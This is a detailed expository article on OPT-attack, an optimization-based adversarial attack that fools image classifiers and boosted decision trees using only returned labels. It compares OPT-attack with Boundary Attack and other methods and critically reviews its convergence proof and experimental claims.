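# OPT-attack: Minhao Cheng and colleagues' optimization-based attack on classifiers that return only a label

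## Attacking a classifier through its labels alone, before July 2018

OPT-attack is an algorithm for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels them. It uses only the labels the classifier returns. Cheng, Le and colleagues introduced it in July 2018 in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, and the same six researchers published a revised version in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognizes a tiger cat in a photograph but reports a bus after a small change to the pixels. Adversarial examples matter for the security of systems like traffic-sign readers and malware filters. They also help measure robustness, because the smallest change found to cause an error puts an upper limit on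 how robust the classifier is.

Researchers call the size of the change the distortion and usually measure it with the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a hundred of them by 0.1 each gives an L2 distortion of 1 and an L∞ distortion of 0.1, while changing one pixel by 1 gives a distortion of 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, cautioned that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

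Attack settings differ in how much the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In the score-based setting, the model is hidden, but every query (one input submitted, one answer returned) gives a score or probability for each class. In the hard-label setting, which Brendel and colleagues call decision-based, a query returns only the predicted class. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) give the example of photo-tagging services such as Google Photos, which label pictures without giving scores. They also explain that people count queries because of their cost. One commercial image classifier charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400.

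An attacker can also avoid most queries by training a substitute model and hoping that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the original. Cheng's group did not use this approach because it usually gives larger distortions and fails more often.

### From gradients to scores to labels

The standard white-box attack in 2018 was Carlini and Wagner's. They began with the obvious statement of the problem: find the smallest change δ to an input x such that the classifier gives x + δ the target label t. Optimization algorithms handle that badly, because the condition on the label is either met or not met. So Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and minimized

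‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. They compared seven candidates for f and built their L2 attack on this one:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Z denotes the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities, and κ is a safety margin, often zero. The loss f is how far the target class's score falls below the highest score. Logits change gradually as pixels change, so f has a slope that gradient descent can follow to reduce it. For an untargeted attack, the loss is how far the original class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes.

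Hiding the gradient does not stop this attack, provided the scores remain visible. Zeroth-order optimization is the minimization of a function by evaluating it at chosen points, without access to its gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, describe it as a loop: estimate the gradient from function values, turn the estimate into a direction of descent, take a step. A common estimate needs only two evaluations. Pick a random direction u, evaluate the function at x and at a nearby point x + μu, and compute

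[f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

which is the slope along u, multiplied by u. The estimate is noisy, since it samples one direction out of d, and its squared error grows in proportion to d. Averaging over several random directions reduces the error and costs more evaluations.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They rebuilt the Carlini-Wagner loss from the probabilities that the model returns and estimated its slope one pixel value at a time, using two queries for each value. A color image has three values per pixel, so a full gradient for a 299 by 299 image would take 536,406 queries. They updated small batches of values instead. Their attack came close to the original white-box attack in success rate and distortion. Four of the five researchers later co-authored OPT-attack.

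An attacker who sees only labels usually cannot tell whether a small change to an image helps. For example, a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, might give a photograph of a cat the scores 0.70 and 0.30. With κ at zero, the untargeted loss is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If a slight change to the photograph moves the scores to 0.69 and 0.31, the loss falls to 0.38, and an attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped and by how much. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker can only enter 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, so the loss is 1 both before and after the change. The finite difference, meaning the change in the loss divided by the size of the step, is then zero. It is also zero for every other small change that leaves the cat score above 0.50. When the score falls below 0.50, the label flips and the loss jumps from 1 to 0.

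When the classifier returns only a label, the loss is a step function, with one constant value where the label is right, another where it is wrong, and a jump at the decision boundary. Around the original photograph, only the distance term of the objective has a slope, and following it leads back to the unaltered photograph. In July 2018, Cheng and colleagues likewise wrote that finite differences fail because small changes to the input do not change the label, which leaves a combinatorial search in a very high-dimensional space.

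Some classifiers have no useful gradient even for an attacker who can see the whole model. Gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT), which Friedman (2001) described in *Greedy function approximation*, add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares input features with fixed thresholds until it reaches a stored number, so a small change to the input either crosses no threshold and leaves the output unchanged, or crosses one and makes the output jump. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, attacked such models by using an integer-programming solver to find the nearest input that changes the prediction, but this method requires access to the trees themselves.

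### Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues listed only a few earlier attacks that worked from labels. Some applied only to linear classifiers and related models. Another trained a substitute model on synthetic data and had succeeded only on simple image sets. The crudest attack moved away from the original in a random direction until the label changed, which gave distortions orders of magnitude larger than a gradient-based attack would. OPT-attack later also searched along a straight line, but optimized its direction. Unlike most attacks, Brendel and colleagues' own method, Boundary Attack, starts with an input that is already misclassified and very far from the original, then brings it closer.

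1. Start from a misclassified input. For an untargeted attack, random noise will do: draw every pixel uniformly from 0 to 255, and draw again if the classifier happens to return the original label. For a targeted attack, use any image that the classifier already places in the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step. Draw Gaussian noise, scale it to a fraction of the current distance from the original, and project the result onto the sphere around the original, so that the distance stays the same.
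3. Move a small way toward the original.
4. Submit the new point to the classifier. If the label is still wrong, continue from there. If the label is right again, discard the point and try another random step from the old one.

Repeating this many times produces a random walk along the decision boundary that drifts toward the original. The attack adjusts its two step lengths as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should stay on the misclassified side. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer do and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts the inward step by a similar rule. The inward step must shrink as the walk approaches the original, and the attack has converged when that step's length reaches zero.

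Boundary Attack did surprisingly well for such a simple procedure. Brendel and colleagues scored each attack by its median squared L2 distortion, divided by the number of input values. In untargeted attacks over 250 images on ResNet-50, a network for classifying ImageNet photographs, Boundary Attack scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Two white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, scored 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ (Carlini and Wagner's) and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ (DeepFool). In targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner's method produced less distortion than Boundary Attack on all three networks tested, most clearly on the ImageNet network VGG-19 (5.7 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.9 × 10⁻⁶).

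Attacks that use only labels also get around defenses that merely hide the gradient. Defensive distillation, a training procedure, had appeared to protect networks because it left gradient-based attacks with almost no gradient to follow. A simple one-step gradient attack failed on the distilled networks, but Boundary Attack succeeded. Its distortion score was slightly higher than on undistilled networks for handwritten digits (4.2 × 10⁻³ against 3.6 × 10⁻³) and a little more than twice as high for the small color images of CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues describe the distortions as "fairly similar", which understates the difference on CIFAR-10, though the changes there were still tiny. They also attacked two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. Those models were harder to fool, and some of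 the altered pictures showed slight visible noise.

Rejected steps account for much of Boundary Attack's query count. The attacker can find out whether a proposed point is still misclassified only by submitting it, so a rejected step uses as many queries as an accepted one but leaves the walk where it was. The attack sets its step lengths so that about half of its sideways steps are rejected. For the complete step, sideways and inward together, Brendel and colleagues suggest a success rate of at least 25%. A rejected step shows that its direction leads back across the boundary, but the attack uses this information only to set its step lengths. Brendel and colleagues proposed, as future work, using past successes and failures to guide the choice of new steps.

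### A substitute score from noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues worked on the label-only problem at the same time and stayed closer to gradient descent. A small change to an image usually leaves its label the same, so they built a replacement for the missing score by measuring the share of noisy copies of an image that keep its label. An image deep inside a class region keeps its label under random noise, while one near the boundary sometimes loses it, so a larger share indicates a more secure label.

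To compute this substitute score, the attack makes 50 copies of the current image, adds a little uniform random noise to each, and submits them all. If the classifier returns only the top label, the score is the fraction of copies that receive the target label. If it returns a ranked list of labels, the score also depends on how high the target label ranks. In the cat-and-dog example, a change that doesn't alter the photograph's own label might still raise the number of copies labeled "dog" from 20 to 23, and the attacker can estimate a slope from that difference.

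The score is useful only near the boundary, because anywhere else all 50 copies get the same label and the score is flat. The rest of the procedure therefore keeps the image near the boundary. Like a targeted Boundary Attack, it starts from an image of the target class. It then alternates between two steps. One confines the image to an L∞ box around the original image and shrinks the box as far as it can without losing the target label. The other moves the image within the box to raise the substitute score, following a zeroth-order estimate of the gradient from random Gaussian probes. Ilyas and colleagues noticed the resemblance to Boundary Attack themselves.

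They tested the label-only attack on an ImageNet classifier with 100 images, randomly chosen target classes and an L∞ limit of 0.05, and it succeeded 90% of the time. Their better-known attack, on the Google Cloud Vision service, used the confidence scores that the service returns, so it isn't evidence that the label-only version works.

This attack needs many queries because it relies on averaging. Each gradient estimate uses 50 probe points, and scoring each point takes 50 labels, one for each copy of the point, so the attack makes 2,500 queries before it first changes the image. The estimate is still rough, because a score based on 50 copies can change only in steps of 0.02, and when about half the copies get the target label, chance alone shifts the score by around 0.07.

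### The complaints of Cheng's group

In the ICLR version of *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call this method "Limited attack" and criticize both it and Boundary Attack for needing very many queries and having no guarantee of convergence. In the July 2018 version, they had made these criticisms only of Boundary Attack, which they called the only current approach. They also softened their wording, from "exponential search time" in the July version to "lots of queries to explore the high-dimensional space" in the ICLR version.

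The complaint about queries is hard to dispute. Both rival groups reported runs of more than a million model calls per image, although Brendel and colleagues said Boundary Attack needs far fewer if the attacker only wants a change too small to see. A convergence guarantee would be a theorem bounding the number of steps an attack can take before it reaches a point where no small adjustment improves the result. Boundary Attack has only a stopping rule and a record of behaving well in experiments. When Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on one image, it settled into two different solutions, one with roughly twice the squared distortion of the other. They considered that stable, and for practical purposes it may be, but an attacker still cannot know in advance how many queries a new image will take.

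## The 2018 method: searching for the direction in which the boundary is nearest

Minhao Cheng, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed OPT-attack with Thong Le of the University of California, Davis, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and Jinfeng Yi of JD AI Research. They presented the revised version at ICLR in New Orleans in May 2019.

A single label rarely shows whether a small change helped, but labels taken at several distances along a straight line locate the point where the label changes. OPT-attack minimizes the distance to that point, a number that can change by small amounts.

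Let x₀ be the original input, y₀ its correct label and f the classifier. A direction θ is a vector with as many entries as the input. For an untargeted attack, Cheng and colleagues define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λ θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀

and for a targeted attack with target label t,

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λ θ/‖θ‖) = t

Dividing θ by its length means that only its direction matters, so λ is the L2 distortion. The attack looks for the direction θ* with the smallest g. The adversarial example is then the point where that ray meets the boundary:

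x* = x₀ + g(θ*) θ*/‖θ*‖

Some rays never reach a misclassified point, and in a targeted attack most rays may miss the target class. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) set g to infinity for such rays in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*.

### How smoothly the distance varies

One of the 2018 illustrations is a classifier in two dimensions that returns 1 when ‖x‖² ≥ 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its boundary is a circle of radius 0.632 around the origin. Suppose the original input is at (0.3, 0), inside the circle. The nearest part of the boundary is directly to the right, at a distance of 0.632 − 0.3 = 0.332. At a right angle to that direction the distance is √(0.4 − 0.09) = 0.557, and toward the far side it is 0.632 + 0.3 = 0.932. For a ray at an angle φ from the nearest direction,

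g = √(0.4 − 0.09 sin²φ) − 0.3 cos φ

which varies smoothly all the way round. An attacker who starts at the right angle and turns the ray one degree toward the near side shortens the distance by about 0.005. Small movements of the input itself would have returned the label 0 every time.

Cheng and colleagues describe g as "usually continuous", meaning that a small change in θ usually makes a small change in g. Their evidence is plots for three classifiers in two dimensions: the circle, a small neural network and a GBDT. They conclude from the last two that g is continuous even when the classifier is not. That may be true of the boundaries they plotted, but not of tree boundaries in general.

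The distance g can be discontinuous, as a constructed example shows. Put x₀ at the origin, and let a single decision tree return the wrong label in two regions: where x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, and everywhere that x₁ ≥ 3. A ray pointing right and very slightly upward enters the first region at a distance of about 1, but one pointing right and very slightly downward passes beneath it and meets no wrong label until x₁ reaches 3. So g jumps from about 1 to about 3 as the ray turns downward past the horizontal.

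g remains hard to optimize if the threshold is slightly above or below x₀. If the first region begins at x₂ = −0.01, the jump happens at a slightly lower angle. If it begins at x₂ = 0.01, g is continuous there but climbs from 1 to 3 while the ray turns by about 0.4 degrees, which is hardly easier for an optimizer. Neural networks can also produce jumps, wherever a ray just misses a bulge in the boundary and continues to a more distant part.

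Later papers make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues (2019), including Hsieh, call the distance "usually smooth within a local region". Ma and colleagues call g "locally continuous". While a ray keeps meeting the same flat piece of a tree's boundary, g is smooth, which is all a descent step needs. But g may not be smooth where the ray moves from one piece to another.

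### Measuring the distance with labels

At first, the attacker does not know how far away the boundary is. OPT-attack submits points at equal intervals along the ray until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval. If the ray points toward an image from another class, the label must change by the time the search reaches that image. The search can miss a misclassified region narrower than the interval and return a more distant crossing of the boundary, so the attack may overestimate g.

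Later rays differ only slightly from ones that the attack has already measured, so it can start from the previous distance v:

1. Submit the point at distance v along the new ray.
2. If the label is still correct, increase the distance by 1% at a time until the label is wrong. If the label is already wrong, decrease the distance by 1% at a time until it is correct.
3. Halve the interval between the correctly classified end and the misclassified end until it is no wider than a chosen tolerance. Return the misclassified end.

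Suppose v is 1, the boundary has moved by less than 1%, and the tolerance is 0.00001 (an illustrative value). One evaluation of g then takes about 12 queries: one at v, one to find the other end of the interval, and ten to shrink the interval by halving from 0.01 to below 0.00001. An evaluation takes many more queries when the distance to the boundary jumps. In the constructed tree example, a ray that points below the horizontal needs about 130 queries, 111 of them to climb from 1 to 3 in steps of 1%.

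In *Sign-OPT*, a successor attack, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) also wrote that an evaluation takes tens of queries. They avoided most of the binary searches by testing only whether the distance had grown or shrunk, and noted that binary search alone works only in a small local region. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, minimized the same distance and still found finite differences inefficient because of the binary searches.

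### Improving the direction

Since the attacker can now compute g, any zeroth-order method can minimize it. Cheng and colleagues chose one called the randomized gradient-free method, which they found worked better than changing one coordinate at a time. It uses the same kind of two-point estimate as score-based attacks, with the distance g in place of a loss computed from scores:

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u

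Here u is a random Gaussian vector and β sets the size of the probe. The attack then updates the direction:

θ ← θ − ηĝ

where η is the step size. If the probe made the distance longer, the update turns θ away from u. If the probe made it shorter, the update turns θ toward u.

The experiments used β = 0.005 throughout. The attack averages the estimates from 20 random directions to reduce the noise. It chooses the step size η by a backtracking line search, which tries a step and shortens it if the result is not good enough. This takes extra queries but makes the attack more stable and avoids tuning η by hand. The attack starts from the direction with the smallest g among 100 random ones.

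Evaluating 20 directions takes about 240 queries at 12 queries per evaluation, not counting the line search. This is about a tenth as many as Ilyas and colleagues' noisy-copies attack uses for one gradient estimate.

The tolerance has to be small because the estimate divides any error in g by β. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the estimated slope along u can be wrong by up to 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.001, it can be wrong by up to 0.2, and the slope at the right angle in the circle example is only 0.3. Each halving takes one query, so the finer tolerance adds only six queries to an evaluation.

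Cheng and colleagues tested different numbers of directions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

| Directions averaged | Average L2 distortion | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0525 | 9,820 |
| 5 | 1.0550 | 59,901 |
| 10 | 1.0345 | 63,652 |
| 15 | 1.0257 | 71,045 |
| 20 | 1.0112 | 126,486 |
| 25 | 1.0098 | 146,516 |

The runs stopped after very different numbers of queries, so the table doesn't show which setting is best for a fixed number of queries. With one direction, the search ended early at about twice the distortion of the other settings, probably because the estimates were too noisy for the line search to find an improvement. Averaging over a few directions helps a lot, but adding more helps very little. Going from 5 directions to 20 doubles the queries and reduces the distortion by only 4%, so an attacker who pays for each query might reasonably have chosen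 5.

### A smoother objective for the L∞ norm

The attack needs a different objective when the limit applies to the L∞ norm. Measuring each ray by its L∞ length would be the obvious choice, but Cheng and colleagues considered that harder to optimize, because the L∞ norm takes the maximum over all pixels. For an L∞ limit of ε, they instead minimize

g(θ) = min over λ of Σᵢ ( max( λ|θᵢ|/‖θ‖∞ − ε, 0 ) )²

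subject to the input x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖∞ having a wrong label (or the target label, in a targeted attack). The sum takes every pixel that exceeds the limit, squares the excess and adds the results together.

For example, suppose the limit is 0.3 and an adversarial example changes three pixels by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first two changes exceed the limit by 0.2 and 0.1, so the objective is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If the attack finds another adversarial example in which the second change is only 0.35, the objective falls to 0.0425, although the largest change is still 0.5. The optimizer can therefore make progress by reducing changes other than the largest. The objective reaches zero once every change is within the limit, so this version looks for any adversarial example within the limit rather than the smallest one.

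### The convergence theorem

In July 2018, Cheng's group presented OPT-attack as the first hard-label attack with a guaranteed convergence rate. The conference version keeps the guarantee but moves the theorem to the appendix.

The theorem assumes that g has a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a constant L₁ times the distance moved. Let d be the number of input values, and let δ, which earlier meant the change to the image, now be a target size for the gradient of g. The attack then needs at most O(d/δ²) iterations to bring the expected squared norm of the gradient, averaged over all iterations, down to δ² or less. The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors. The bound doubles when the number of input values doubles, and quadruples when δ is halved. The theorem also requires β to be at most δ/(dL₁) and the error in each evaluation of g to be O(βδ²).

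This bound counts iterations. The number of queries is larger because every iteration includes binary searches, but only by a modest factor, since the number of halvings grows with the logarithm of the required precision. A larger problem is that the experiments used different settings from the theorem. The proof uses one random direction per iteration and a fixed step size, 1/(4(d + 4)L₁), while the experiments averaged 20 directions and used a line search. They also kept β at 0.005 for every dataset. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that β satisfies the theorem's condition only if δ is at least 3.9 times L₁. Nobody knows L₁ for a real classifier, but if it were 1, the theorem would guarantee only that the average squared gradient norm is at most about 15, which is very weak for distances of around 1.

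Cheng and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the guarantee holds "under mild assumptions". The assumption about the gradient is mild for a smoothly curved boundary such as the circle, but not for a tree. It fails at jumps and at corners, where two flat pieces of the boundary meet and the slope changes abruptly. Cheng and colleagues add, without a proof, that they could obtain a bound of O(d²/δ³) when g has corners but is still Lipschitz continuous, meaning that g changes at a limited rate. Neither this bound nor the earlier analysis they cite for this case covers jumps. The earlier analysis has a factor of d³ and bounds the gradient of a smoothed version of the function.

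Because g depends only on the direction of θ, making θ ten times longer leaves g unchanged but divides its gradient by ten. A small gradient therefore indicates progress only if the length of θ stays fixed. For the same reason, the gradient grows without limit as θ shrinks toward zero, so the Lipschitz condition can hold only if θ stays away from zero.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, a direction from which very small turns barely change the distance. That direction may not give the smallest distortion. In the circle example, the far direction is also stationary, and its distance of 0.932 is the largest possible. Descent would normally move away from that point, but it can settle in a local minimum, where every small turn increases the distance even though a better direction exists elsewhere.

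Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, measured how much the starting point matters. They ran Sign-OPT, which minimizes the same function g, from about 400 random starting points on an MNIST image. Against a neural network, the final distortions ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. Against a GBDT, they ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so an unlucky start could triple the distortion. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, explain the problem with a drawing of a boundary made by three small trees. An attack that follows this boundary has to go around a corner farther from the original to reach a better adversarial point, so it rejects the move and stays where it is. OPT-attack chooses the best of 100 starting directions, which should help, but the direction with the shortest distance at the start may not lead to the shortest distance at the end.

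The proof has a gap. Errors in g bias the gradient estimate, which adds a term proportional to the average gradient norm. To bound this term, Cheng and colleagues state without argument that the average norm is at most δ². But the theorem is meant to show that the average *squared* norm is at most δ², which would imply only that the average norm is at most δ. When δ is less than 1, δ² is smaller than δ, so the proof assumes a stronger bound than the theorem would give.

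A smaller evaluation error repairs this step. Let τ be the largest error in g and G the gradient norm at a given iteration (strictly, the norm for the smoothed version of g that the proof uses). Each of the two evaluations can be wrong by τ, and the random vector u has an average length of at most √d, so the bias is at most 2τ√d/β. Apart from the step size, which multiplies everything here, the unwanted term is at most G times that bias. For any two numbers, ab ≤ a²/4 + b², so the term is no larger than

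G²/4 + 4dτ²/β²

For each iteration, the proof already subtracts G²/2 for the progress made by descent, which more than offsets G²/4. If τ is O(βδ/√d), the remainder is of order δ², and the bound stays at O(d/δ²) iterations.

The repair also adds little work. With δ at 0.1 and the same constants, τ has to be about 3 times smaller than the published condition requires for an MNIST image, which adds about two halvings to each evaluation. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, τ has to be about 39 times smaller, which adds five or six.

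## The authors' experiments on neural networks and decision trees

The case for OPT-attack depends mainly on experiments, because the convergence theorem gives no query count for a real classifier. Cheng and colleagues attacked 100 random validation images from each of three datasets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used small networks with four convolutional layers, which labeled 99.5% and 82.5% of test images correctly. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50, which labeled 76.15% correctly.

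Cheng and colleagues ran Boundary Attack using its authors' code in Foolbox, a software library of attacks. They used the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack as a reference for the lowest distortion that could be expected. All three attacks eventually fooled the network on every image, so they compared the attacks by average L2 distortion and average number of queries.

The July 2018 version contained only these L2 comparisons and a test on decision trees. The conference version repeats all those figures and adds a comparison with Ilyas and colleagues' attack under an L∞ limit, a baseline of random directions, and medians alongside the averages. It is also the first version to mention starting from the best of 100 random directions. The L2 figures did not change, so the group probably used that start in July too.

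### How many queries the attack saves

Both versions conclude that OPT-attack reaches smaller or similar distortion with "3-4 times less queries". These are the untargeted results, with each attack stopped at different points:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.122 at 60,293 queries | 0.158 at 123,879 | 5.98 at 123,407 |
| Boundary Attack, longer run | 1.109 at 143,357 | 0.150 at 220,144 | 3.77 at 260,797 |
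| OPT-attack | 1.188 at 22,940 | 0.205 at 40,941 | 6.98 at 71,100 |
| OPT-attack, longer run | 1.049 at 51,683 | 0.163 at 77,327 | 4.71 at 127,086 |
| OPT-attack, longest run | 1.011 at 126,486 | 0.145 at 133,662 | 3.11 at 237,342 |
| Carlini-Wagner (white-box) | 0.992 | 0.101 | 1.94 |

On MNIST, the run in OPT-attack's middle row beats both of Boundary Attack's runs. The longer of those used 2.8 times as many queries as OPT-attack, but the shorter used only 1.2 times as many. On CIFAR-10, OPT-attack's longest run beats Boundary Attack's longest, which used 1.6 times as many queries. On ImageNet, Boundary Attack used 1.1 times as many queries, but OPT-attack's distortion was also 18% lower.

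These pairs understate OPT-attack's query savings a little, because it ends with the smaller distortion in each. Linear interpolation between neighboring OPT-attack rows gives a fairer estimate of how many queries it needs to match Boundary Attack's distortion. On MNIST, OPT-attack would reach a distortion of 1.109 after about 39,000 queries and 1.122 after about 37,000, while Boundary Attack uses 3.6 and 1.6 times as many queries, respectively. The corresponding ratios are 1.3 and 1.9 on CIFAR-10, and 1.3 and 1.4 on ImageNet.

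A factor of 3 to 4 does appear in the data, at one point on one dataset. Boundary Attack had almost stopped improving on MNIST by its first row in the table, and another 83,000 queries lowered its distortion by only 1.2%. Any attack that gets below a curve this flat will seem far more efficient if it is compared with the far end of the curve. Cheng and colleagues give the factor specifically for MNIST in the body of the paper, but in their conclusion they don't limit it to MNIST. They also say that a plot of distortion against query budget shows a speedup of nearly 2 times, which better summarizes the untargeted results.

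The medians show much the same pattern. In the longest runs, OPT-attack's median query count was 11% lower than Boundary Attack's on MNIST, 32% lower on CIFAR-10 and 6% lower on ImageNet. Its median distortion was 6%, 1% and 26% lower, respectively. The paper gives no error ranges, and with 100 images the 1% difference on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. The ImageNet difference is more convincing. OPT-attack's median distortion there was 2.07, well below its average of 3.11, so a minority of difficult images accounts for much of the average.

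Brendel and colleagues had found that Boundary Attack performed about as well as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack in untargeted attacks. Cheng's group attributes this to Brendel and colleagues' use of one fixed value for the constant c in the white-box attack's objective. When Cheng's group searched for the best c for each image, the white-box attack had the lowest distortion on all three datasets. They call OPT-attack's distortion "slightly worse" on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That is fair for MNIST, where the difference is 2%, but not for CIFAR-10, where it is 43%.

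The random baseline tests whether optimizing the direction helps. It tries 300,000 random directions per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 480,000 on ImageNet, and counts how often any of them gives an adversarial example within a set distortion. It succeeded on 2% of MNIST images within a distortion of 1.0, on 10% of CIFAR-10 images within 0.15, and on no ImageNet images within 3.11. Cheng and colleagues contrast these low rates with the 100% success of the other attacks, which is misleading because the other attacks had no distortion limit. For a fairer comparison, OPT-attack's median distortions show that it met the same limits on a little under half of the MNIST images and on more than half of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, which is still a very large advantage over random search.

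### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, the group used the next class in order as the target, so an image of a 3 had to be classified as a 4. OPT-attack had its best result here, reaching a distortion of 1.852 on MNIST after 46,248 queries. Boundary Attack reached a slightly higher 1.867 after 192,018 queries, 4.2 times as many.

On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack achieved lower distortion than OPT-attack. After about 141,000 queries, Boundary Attack's distortion was 0.221 and OPT-attack's was 0.237. Even after 186,753 queries, OPT-attack had only reached 0.230. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their attack "converges to a slightly worse solution" there, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim in their conclusion. OPT-attack may have done worse because it settled in a local minimum.

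The L∞ test was also targeted, and it used 50 ImageNet images and a different network, Inception V3. It compared OPT-attack with Limited-attack, Ilyas and colleagues' noisy-copies method. Each run could use at most a million queries.

| L∞ limit | Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | OPT-attack | 100% | 167,080 | 119,925 |
| 0.30 | Limited-attack | 100% | 436,561 | 295,918 |
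| 0.15 | OPT-attack | 90% | 310,952 | 183,217 |
| 0.15 | Limited-attack | 50% | 896,558 | 981,272 |

OPT-attack's advantage is clearer here than in most of the L2 results. It used 2.6 times fewer queries on average at the looser limit and 2.9 times fewer at the tighter one, where it also succeeded on 45 images, compared with 25 for the other attack.

Both limits are loose, since 0.15 allows every pixel value to change by about 38 of the 255 brightness levels. Ilyas and colleagues used a limit of 0.05, and some of their runs took more than a million queries, so the query cap in Cheng's test probably ended many runs early. Cheng's group also found that the original Limited-attack code undercounted its queries, and they used a corrected version. The test supports OPT-attack for an attacker with up to a million queries and a loose limit, but it doesn't show which attack would do better at 0.05.

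### Decision trees that return only labels

Cheng and colleagues then attacked two gradient-boosted tree models, which they had trained with the widely used library LightGBM. The MNIST model had 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each and labeled 98.09% of digits correctly. The other model had 255 trees with up to 500 leaves each and classified particle collisions from the physics dataset HIGGS. It scored 0.8457 on AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

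| Model | Short run | Middle run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.346 at 4,229 queries | 0.218 at 11,139 | 0.170 at 29,598 |
| MNIST | 0.611 at 5,125 | 0.558 at 11,858 | 0.551 at 32,230 |

The attack clearly works on decision trees. On MNIST it needed about half the L2 distortion it needed against the neural network, and far fewer queries. The HIGGS figures are harder to interpret, because the paper gives a scale for pixel values but none for the physics measurements.

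The table doesn't compare OPT-attack with any other attack, although Boundary Attack also needs only labels and could have run on the same models. The results therefore show that OPT-attack can fool boosted trees, but not that it does so better than the alternatives. They also don't show how close it came to the smallest possible change. On MNIST the distortion fell by only 1% between the middle and long runs, which could mean that the attack had nearly reached the minimum or that it was stuck.

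In both versions, Cheng and colleagues write that this result "firstly uncovers the vulnerability of GBDT models". That is wrong, because Kantchelian and colleagues had shown this vulnerability in 2015. They trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then looked for the smallest change to each of 100 test images that would fool each model. The boosted trees and the random forest (a model that combines many separately trained trees) were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%. They were also the easiest to fool on all four measures of distortion.

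Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack turns each threshold comparison in the trees into a yes-or-no variable for the integer-programming solver. Constraints keep these variables consistent (a pixel below 0.2 is also below 0.5), select one leaf in each tree and require the selected leaves' values to add up to the wrong class. They also proved that deciding whether any input makes an ensemble give a particular output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble.

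Earlier work had also attacked non-neural classifiers through queries. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes black-box attacks on PDFrate and Hidost, two detectors of malicious PDF files. Those attacks altered whole files until one got past the detector, whereas OPT-attack looks for the smallest change to the input features.

In 2018, OPT-attack still added a way to use only labels to search for small distortions that fool boosted trees. An attacker did not need to see the trees, and the method also ran on models too large for the solver.

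### Checking the attack against the exact minimum

Researchers soon used OPT-attack to measure defenses. Kantchelian and colleagues had tried to harden boosted trees by adding adversarial examples to the training data in every round. This made the model harder to fool with large changes to a few pixels, but easier to fool by every other measure. In 2019, Chen and colleagues changed the rule for choosing a tree's splits. Their method assumes that an attacker can push any training point near a threshold to the other side, and it picks the split that performs best in the worst case. To save time, it checks only four cases: the nearby points all stay put, all move left, all move right, or all switch sides.

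They measured the result with the L∞ version of OPT-attack and, where the solver could finish, with Kantchelian's exact attack, which finds the minimum distortion. On small models the two attacks gave similar results. OPT-attack's average distortion was 0.215 on a four-tree breast-cancer model, compared with a true minimum of 0.201, and 0.060 on a 20-tree diabetes model, compared with 0.047. The gap was much larger on a 1,000-tree model for telling 2s from 6s, where OPT-attack's average was 0.168 and the minimum was 0.064.

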